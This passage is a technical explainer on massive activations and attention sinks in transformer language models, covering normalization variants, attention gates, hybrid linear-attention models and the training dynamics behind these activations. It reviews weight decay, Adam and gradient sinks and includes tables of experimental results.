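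The third alternative, DynamicTanh, replaces RMSNorm with a function that treats every entry separately:

$$\text{DyT}(x)_j = g_j \tanh(\alpha x_j) + b_j$$

Here $g_j$, $b_j$ and $\alpha$ are learned, and $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\tanh$ turns an entry of 2,622 into 1 and an entry of 0.2 into about 0.1. In the LLaMA2-7B example, RMSNorm turned the same two entries into roughly 55 and 0.004. With DynamicTanh, a huge entry can't shrink the others towards zero.

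| Normalization | Largest value | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block inputs only (baseline) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

All three greatly reduce the largest value, and none makes perplexity worse. Attention sinks remain about as common as before, except with DynamicTanh, where they are more common. A model can therefore form sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the DynamicTanh model still uses the first token as a fixed reference point, but they don't explain how.

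They take the drop to 92 as confirmation that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. The drop could have another cause. That variant computes the value vectors and feed-forward outputs from the residual stream without normalizing it. An entry in the thousands would dominate them, so training would tend to avoid it whatever its effect on queries and keys.

Owen and colleagues found similar results with DynamicTanh in a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model, also trained on 100 billion tokens. The largest value fell from 1,416 to 47, and attention to the usual tokens weakened but persisted. They argue that this is evidence against normalization being the key to attention sinks. The result shows that sinks don't require normalization, but models with RMSNorm may still rely on it to form them, and DynamicTanh models may have learned a different method.

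### Giving attention another way to do nothing

If sinks are a way of switching heads off, a model with a direct switch shouldn't need them. To test this, Sun, Canziani and colleagues added gates to the attention output:

$$o' = \sigma(W_g x) \odot o$$

Here $o$ is the output of the heads, $x$ is the token's current normalized vector, and $\sigma$ turns each gate into a number between 0 and 1. The model can have one gate for every dimension of a head, one for each head, or a single gate for the whole token. The researchers compared these with gates that are the same for every token and gates that depend only on a token's position or original embedding.

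| Gate depends on | Gates | Largest value | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current vector | Per dimension | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Current vector | Per head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Current vector | One per token | 316 | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| Nothing | Per dimension | 1,922 | 42.2% | 10.1 |
| Nothing | Per head | 1,884 | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Nothing | One per token | 1,797 | 44.3% | 10.2 |
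| Position | Not specified | 1,755 | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Token embedding | Not specified | 1,966 | 31.1% | 10.0 |

Giving each head or dimension its own gate nearly eliminates attention sinks, but only if the gate depends on the token's current vector. A single gate per token is less effective, probably because it can't turn off one head while leaving another on. The failure of fixed gates to have the same effect is good evidence that sinks act as a context-dependent switch. It also suggests that sinks account for much of the incentive for massive activations, although values of around 200 remain when sinks are almost gone.

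Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier added a learned key and value to every attention head, so that the model would no longer need to use a real token as a fixed bias. This prevented massive activations in GPT-2, and Owen and colleagues reproduced the result. In the latter group's Llama-style model, however, the largest activation rose slightly, from 1,416 to 1,512. Attention went to the extra key in layers 3 to 6, then returned to the start token.

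The usual definition of massive activations, which compares the largest value with the median, gives odd results here. The extra keys raised the median from 0.8 to 3.1, so the largest value fell from about 1,770 times the median to 488 times. By this definition, the model no longer has massive activations, but Owen and colleagues reasonably count the method as a failure. Another method, which rescales the weights during training to limit their variance, reduced the largest value to 235, but the median fell to 0.2, so that model still meets the definition.

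Fewer sinks don't always mean smaller massive activations. Reducing each attention head from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered the sink ratio to 4.1% and the largest value to 291, though perplexity rose to 11.3. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained the baseline only on predictions from position 1,024 onward, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% while the largest value rose to 38,470. If sinks were the only reason for massive activations, this model should have had smaller ones. However, the sink ratio may be misleading here, because the researchers measured it on 64-token texts and the model had never trained on predictions at such early positions.

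### Gemma-2 and other released models

Gemma-2 is the clearest exception among widely used models. Like the sandwich model, it normalizes both the input and output of every block. Oh and colleagues found that Gemma-2's largest values rise over many layers and then fall, without the long plateau seen in Llama models. The largest entries of its intermediate states are also much smaller than those of other models.

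Oh and colleagues found that zeroing even a large number of the weight rows they identified hardly changed Gemma-2's accuracy. The rows are in layer 2 of the 2B model, layer 1 of the 9B model and layer 10 of the 27B model. Zeroing the layer's entire gate and up matrices, which makes the feed-forward block output zero, also hardly changed accuracy.

GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 have no output norms, and the large value on their start token appears abruptly in one early feed-forward block. In Gemma-2-2B, which has output norms, the value grows a little in every layer. The norms probably explain the difference. Before the learned weights are applied, no entry in a normalized vector can exceed 48, the square root of the model's 2,304 dimensions. The weight for dimension 334, where the start token's largest value lies, is typically about 6. One block can therefore add at most about 288 to that dimension,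 so reaching 3,000 would take at least eleven blocks.

An output norm reliably limits the size of a block's output only if those learned weights stay small. Gemma-3 normalizes its block outputs too, yet Owen and colleagues report that its activations exceed 65,536, which is roughly the largest number the 16-bit float16 format can hold and more than a hundred times the largest value in the retrained sandwich model.

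Owen and colleagues also repeated the zeroing test on many more models. These are some of their results on WikiText, with a start token before the text.

| Model | How the values rise | Perplexity: intact | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Suddenly | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Falcon-7B | In a few quick steps | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Falcon-2-11B | In several steps | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gradually | 8.05 | 101.73 |
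| Gemma-2-9B | Gradually | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Gradually | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | Gradually | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | Suddenly | 30.42 | 30.57 |

Owen and colleagues noticed a weak pattern in which zeroing massive activations does the most harm in models where they rise suddenly, stay flat through the middle layers and fall suddenly. The test's design could explain much of this pattern, because it zeroes the values only once, where they first appear. In a model that builds them up gradually, later blocks may build them up again, so a small effect doesn't prove that the model can work without them.

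Two models don't fit this explanation well. GPT-2's values rise suddenly, yet losing them does almost no harm, perhaps because the model can identify the first token from its position information. Losing the values badly degrades Gemma-2-2B, even though they rise gradually. That model evidently depends on the values themselves, although zeroing the weights of a single feed-forward block has little effect on it. However, Oh and colleagues measured accuracy and Owen and colleagues measured perplexity, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

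OLMo-2-7B is the only model in the study with no massive activations either with or without a start token. The earlier OLMo-7B has them, and zeroing them raised its perplexity from 7.14 to 15,550. OLMo-2 normalizes block outputs instead of inputs, and also normalizes queries and keys. This design closely resembles that of the retrained variant whose largest value was 92. OLMo-2's developers also made other changes between the two versions, but the retraining experiment makes normalization the most likely reason for the difference.

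Gemma-3 also differs in which tokens carry massive activations. In its 4B and 12B versions, as in Falcon-7B, massive activations can appear on words with a clear meaning, such as "polished" and "cold".

### Models that mix two kinds of attention

Some recent models use ordinary softmax attention in only a few layers. The other layers use linear attention, which is cheaper for long texts because it stores what it has read in a table of fixed size:

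$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t S_t$$

At each token $t$, a linear-attention layer updates its table $S$ with the token's key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ and reads from the table with the query $q_t$. The factor $F_t$ controls how much of the old content remains. The layer has no softmax forcing its attention weights to add up to one, so it has less need for a sink.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations in these hybrid models spike just before each layer with ordinary ("full") attention, rather than following the usual pattern of one early rise and a long plateau.

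The researchers tested five kinds of linear attention, including Gated DeltaNet, in 24-layer models with two full-attention layers. For each of 500 texts, they tracked the token that received the most attention, called the sink token. In at least 99.4% of cases, its largest value in each run of linear layers came in the last layer before full attention, compared with 9.1% for a randomly chosen layer. Other tokens often peaked in the same layer, but only slightly. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models with Gated DeltaNet, the sink token's peak was typically about eight times its largest earlier value in the run, compared with about 1.2 times for other tokens.

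More full-attention layers bring the pattern closer to that of a standard model. In the same Gated DeltaNet family, the average value between spikes was 18% of the neighbouring spikes when one layer in twelve had full attention, 27% with one in six, and 78% with one in three. With full attention in every layer, the spikes merge into the usual plateau.

Su, Sun and colleagues trained three small models that were identical except that their single full-attention layer was at layer 4, 12 or 20. The spike always formed just before that layer, weakly at layer 4 and most strongly at layer 20. This is strong evidence that the spike's position depends on where full attention is rather than on a fixed depth in the network.

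They also traced one spike on a single token and dimension. Layer 11 writes the large value, the token acts as an attention sink in layer 12, and layer 12 then writes an opposite value that cancels most of it. The same sequence occurs in LLaMA2-7B, but there it spans about 30 layers instead of two.

A hybrid model can therefore have several sources of large values, some of them late in the network. The finding of one early source is still correct for the standard models researchers studied, but it seems to depend on those models having full attention in every layer. With full attention in every layer, a value written near the start is available to nearly all the attention blocks. If only layer 12 can use the value, writing it in layer 11 is enough. That would explain where the writes occur, though Su, Sun and colleagues haven't shown that training places them there for this reason.

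The same alignment appears in 12 released models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters, but it isn't always as exact. In Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B, the sink token peaked just before full attention in 75% of cases. Between spikes, the values in the Qwen3.5 models averaged only 14 to 24, well below the usual threshold of 100 for massive activations. Qwen3.5 has gates on its full-attention outputs, which fits the results from gated attention. When the researchers added such gates to their own small models, the spikes shrank but didn't disappear.

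Limiting the feed-forward block has less effect. In one of a matched pair of small hybrids, Su, Sun and colleagues capped the gate's contribution at 4 and the up projection's at 25, so no intermediate entry could exceed 100. The first token's largest value before full attention was 241, compared with 261 in the uncapped model. The capped model could have compensated with larger down-projection weights or more active entries, or a value of 261 may not have required any entry above 100. The test used only one random seed.

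When a token loses its massive activations, RMSNorm enlarges its other entries. The hybrids also help separate the effects of these two changes. Su, Sun and colleagues zeroed the first token's four largest entries before every full-attention layer in six models, and average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. In a further test, they kept RMSNorm's denominator at its original value so that the other entries stayed small. Accuracy still fell substantially, so in these models at least, much of the damage comes from losing the large values themselves.

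## How does the early layer come to do this during training?

Massive activations are absent before training and develop early in it, on dimensions that differ from run to run. Weight decay limits how large they grow, and the optimiser affects whether they concentrate on a few dimensions. Researchers have not yet explained why massive activations arise in one particular layer and dimension.

At each training step, the model predicts some text, and backpropagation computes each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the prediction error would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimiser uses these gradients to adjust the weights. Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. A weight with a tiny but steady gradient can therefore change as fast as one with a large gradient.

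### The curve over training

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues followed the ratio of the largest value to the median in all 188 layers of the nine Pythia models, from step 0 to step 143,000. In the first few layers and the last one or two, the ratio rises quickly, peaks within the first 60,000 steps and then falls. In the middle layers of the larger models, it keeps rising until the end of training, but more and more slowly.

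One formula fits both shapes:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\kappa x}\log(x) + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0$$

Here $t$ is the training step, $A$ sets the height of the curve, $\kappa$ sets how soon it turns down, and $\gamma$ and $t_0$ stretch and shift the time axis. $K$ is the level the curve eventually approaches. The average $R^2$ is 0.984, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A high $R^2$ is easier to reach here because the formula has five adjustable parameters and the curves are smooth. The layers also aren't independent, since the middle layers of a model mostly carry the same massive activation. The formula implies that the middle layers would eventually peak and decline, but training ended too soon to test this.

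The researchers then tried to predict the five parameters from the layer's position and the model's depth, width and number of attention heads. On layers held out for testing, the best $R^2$ was 0.85 for $K$ and 0.66 for $\kappa$, but only 0.06 for $\gamma$, which largely determines the timing. All the layers come from nine closely related models, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a new design.

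Having fewer heads relative to the model's width predicted a higher $K$. The retraining experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues only partly support this. When they replaced 512 small heads with 32 large ones, the largest value rose from 1,205 to 3,818. But when they kept head size fixed and reduced the number of heads from 32 to 8, the largest value fell to 1,253.

### Growth against weight decay

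The ratio can rise even while the massive activation is shrinking. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, by three of the same researchers, tracks the activation values in new models with 51 million to 380 million parameters. In one layer of the smallest model, the largest value peaked near step 20,000 and then fell, but the ratio rose throughout training, to about 400, because the median fell faster. The values in 382 of that layer's 398 sizeable dimensions also rose and then declined.

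To test the role of weight decay, the researchers took a checkpoint near the peak and trained it for another 8,000 steps, with and without decay. Without decay, the median activation kept rising. With decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update) and by 18% when the learning rate decreased on its usual schedule. The massive activation was noisier and levelled off at a constant learning rate, so this experiment is stronger evidence about activations in general than about the largest one.

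A second experiment measured the massive activation directly, with decay coefficients $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.4. With stronger decay, the activation peaked earlier and at a lower value. The peak height was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling $\lambda$ roughly halves it. With no decay, the activation did not peak during the run.

The researchers explain this as a balance between growth and decay, which shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. Let $|w|$ be the combined length of the weights that write to the massive dimension, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $p$ the optimiser's push to make those weights longer. Then

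$$\frac{d|w|}{dt} = \eta\,(p - \lambda |w|)$$

and growth stops when $p = \lambda|w|$. If the push weakens as the weights grow, so that $p = c/|w|$ for some constant $c$, the length at the peak is

$$|w|_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

The researchers inferred this form of $p$ from the measured peaks, so the peaks can't independently test it. But this form also implies that $|w|$ should grow with the square root of training time at a constant learning rate until decay becomes important, and the measured weights did grow that way.

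The model doesn't explain why the massive activation fell from about 45 to 37, which is too small to count as massive by the usual threshold. During the decline, the length of its weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5, but the activation produced per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. The researchers say they don't know why the same weights came to produce less activation. It's also hard to see why the weights kept growing after the peak if growth and decay were in balance there.

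### A few dimensions take over

Three training runs of Pythia-410M, identical except for the random seed, ended with completely different leading dimensions:

| Run | Three largest dimensions |
|---|---|
| Default seed | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The layer where the values first appear, the number of leading dimensions and even the token that carries them can also change with the seed. In the default run, the three dimensions that ended up largest were already the largest by about step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training.

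Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the three dimensions' share of the sink token's squared norm rose further, from 55% to 99%, while mid-ranked dimensions faded at different times. The three gained about 2.9 times as much as the rest lost, so those losses can't account for all of the three dimensions' growth.

The three dimensions partly substitute for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of them reduced the average attention to the first token by at most 0.015, but removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

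Raw gradients are too weak to maintain these dimensions against weight decay. The push from the gradients was about 0.0001 of the weights' length, compared with Pythia's decay coefficient of 0.01. After Adam's rescaling, the push on the large dimensions exceeded the decay, while the push on random dimensions stayed near zero. However, dimensions that later collapsed received about as much push as those that survived, so this doesn't explain which ones survived.

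### Is Adam responsible?

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) identifies the Adam optimiser as the main cause of large activations. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so it can favour individual dimensions in a way that plain gradient descent does not. The researchers compared optimisers on small GPT-2 models with a softmax modified to prevent attention sinks. The largest activation was 432 with Adam, 302 with RMSProp, a related method, and 13 to 18 with plain gradient descent, which needed eight times as many training steps.

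They then built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients into random directions, applies Adam's rescaling there and rotates the result back. This stops the optimiser from favouring the model's own dimensions. They tested it with and without softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head can give little attention to every token. The table shows the largest value on the first token, averaged over layers.

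| Model | Standard | Softmax-1 only | OrthoAdam only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M | 1,856 | 305 | 1,420 | 93 |
| GPT-2, 130M | 7,018 | 1,134 | 4,285 | 318 |
| Llama-2 design, 130M | 4,623 | 1,340 | 4,686 | 161 |

Preventing attention sinks cut the first token's largest value by 71% to 84% across the three models, while changing only the optimiser made little difference in the Llama model. This counts against Kaul and colleagues' view that attention sinks and large activations are unrelated. Their argument is stronger for outlier features, which affect many tokens. In the larger GPT-2 model in the table, OrthoAdam alone cut the largest value on later tokens from 1,015 to 433, while softmax-1 alone lowered it only to 967.

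The optimiser may mainly determine how a token's magnitude is spread across its dimensions. In a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 model with both changes, the first token's largest value still averaged 388. But the token's values roughly followed a bell curve, so many others must also have been large enough that 388 was no longer exceptional.

Like Adam, standard RMSNorm treats dimensions separately, because it learns a weight for each one. Most of these models used a version with a single learned weight instead. When Kaul and colleagues restored the separate weights in a model with both OrthoAdam and softmax-1, the largest value rose from 44 to 737.

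### Gradients that collect at the sink

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that massive activations damp the gradients that build up at attention sinks. If token $t$ gives a share $a_{ts}$ of its attention to token $s$, the gradient for the value vector of $s$ is

$$\nabla v_s = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, \nabla y_t$$

where $\nabla y_t$ is the gradient for the head's output at token $t$. Suppose that 100 later tokens each give the first token 80% of their attention. If their gradients all have length 1 and point the same way, the first token's value vector receives a gradient of length 80. Even if they point in random directions, the typical length is about 8.

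In models with up to 9 billion parameters, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Chen and colleagues call this a gradient sink.

RMSNorm divides the gradient passing back through it by roughly the root mean square of the token's vector. In the LLaMA2-7B example from the beginning, the first token has a root mean square of 48, compared with about 0.2 for an ordinary token, so its gradient would shrink about 240 times as much. A large value written by an early layer would have this effect at every later RMSNorm until another block cancelled it, which may be one reason why it appears early.

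To test the explanation, the researchers damped the gradients in another way. Their method, V-scale, replaces each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat{v} = \frac{|v|^2}{|v|^2 + C}\, v$$

where $C$ is learned for each head. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so the change mainly affects them and the gradients that return through them. In a model with 300 million parameters, it reduced the first token's gradient from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. Massive activations became much smaller, while attention sinks remained.

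V-scale also changes the model's predictions, so Chen and colleagues trained a control that left the value vectors unchanged and damped only the gradients. The massive activations shrank by a similar amount. In both models, the largest drop was in the output of the feed-forward blocks, which neither method alters directly. In a one-billion-parameter model, V-scale barely changed perplexity on WikiText (22.83, compared with 22.84 without it).

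This is good evidence that gradients at the sink contribute to massive activations in these models. But the explanation is incomplete, because training optimises for lower prediction error and does not directly favour smaller gradients. Some further step must turn a large gradient into a large activation.

The explanation also concerns the length of the whole vector. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* removed large dimensions one at a time in its 51-million-parameter model, and the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the token's root mean square, whichever dimension was missing. The researchers also doubled the weights behind the largest dimension and resumed training. Within 300 steps, training removed 73% of the excess in root mean square. When they spread the same excess over 16 dimensions, training removed 71%. The need to damp gradients could therefore explain why the first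 token's vector is long, but Adam or the learned RMSNorm weights would have to explain why most of that length lies in a few dimensions.

Another hypothesis is that massive activations arise because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final answer. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) put the two in separate channels in models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. The models still developed massive activations on the start token, in the protected channel that held the answer.

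### Sinks and shrinking value vectors

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes a feedback loop between attention sinks and small value vectors. The researchers trained tiny transformers on an artificial task in which the next character usually depended only on the current one. After any of three trigger characters, however, the model had to copy the character before the trigger. Attention was needed only for copying.

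When a head has nothing useful to add, attending to the start token does little harm if that token's value vector is small, so training increases this attention. As the start token receives more attention, any unwanted content in its value vector does more harm, so training shrinks the vector further. Guo and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, these two changes reinforce each other, and they observed both during the training of OLMo-7B.

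Massive activations aren't part of the feedback loop, which can occur without them in a one-layer model. Vectors of very large norm appeared on the start token only in models with at least three layers. They disappeared when Guo and colleagues replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, or softmax with ReLU, which lets a head attend to nothing. Guo and colleagues conclude that the large norms come from the interaction between the feedback loop and Adam. This agrees with Kaul and colleagues' finding that both the optimiser and softmax matter. However, Guo and colleagues' task is so simple that it's unclear how far the result applies to language models.

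### Learning rate, weight decay and training length

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also varied the training settings of their 7-billion-parameter baseline. In the table, $\beta_2$ controls how heavily Adam weights past gradients when it estimates a gradient's typical size.

| Setting changed | Largest value | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
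| 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |
| Learning rate four times lower | 1,447 | 18.6% | 11.8 |
| Learning rate four times higher | 2,723 | 39.2% | 10.2 |
| Learning rate not lowered during training | 2,870 | 56.8% | 10.7 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 1,855 | 20.9% | 10.7 |

The weight-decay result fits the life-cycle account well, since without decay nothing in the balance equation stops the weights from growing. The extra size brought no benefit, as perplexity was slightly worse and sinks were less common. Gu and colleagues likewise found that weight decay encourages attention sinks, so decay seems to promote sinks while limiting massive activations. It may also help build the mechanism behind massive activations, if it makes the gate and up weights more alike, as the study of NVFP4 pretraining suggests.

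The other results fit a rise followed by a decline. A low learning rate may leave the model in the growth phase, while a high one or a longer run may carry it past the peak. But the drop from 3,818 to 1,848 is much larger than the declines of 11% to 22% in the leading dimensions of the life-cycle study's small model. A 200-billion-token run is also not necessarily a continuation of a 100-billion-token run, because the learning rate usually falls more slowly in a longer run. The baseline's values at intermediate checkpoints would show whether the activations had peaked.

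With twice as many tokens, sinks became more common while massive activations became smaller, which is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the gradient explanation. But the researchers did not measure gradients, and more sinks don't necessarily mean larger ones, since gradients may weaken as the model's predictions improve.

### Why this layer and this dimension?

The choice of dimension depends on the random seed, but nobody has identified what favors one dimension over the others. It could be the initial weights, the order of the training data, or small differences that Adam amplifies. The life-cycle study tested several explanations for why some leading dimensions survive while others collapse, and none worked. It's equally unclear why a block comes to respond to a particular gating dimension.

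Chance may also influence which token carries the values. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens attend to one another freely, making them equally visible, the first token had no special advantage and the fifth attracted the most attention.

The choice of layer is more constrained. In standard models, nearly every attention block can use a massive activation written by an early layer. This favours early layers but doesn't explain why the activations appear at layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B. The balance equation can't distinguish between layers, because it combines the weights that write to a dimension across all of them. Tracking the three feed-forward projections separately in every early layer, from the first few hundred training steps and over several seeds, would show whether one block has an advantage from the start or several begin to produce massive activations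 before one becomes dominant.
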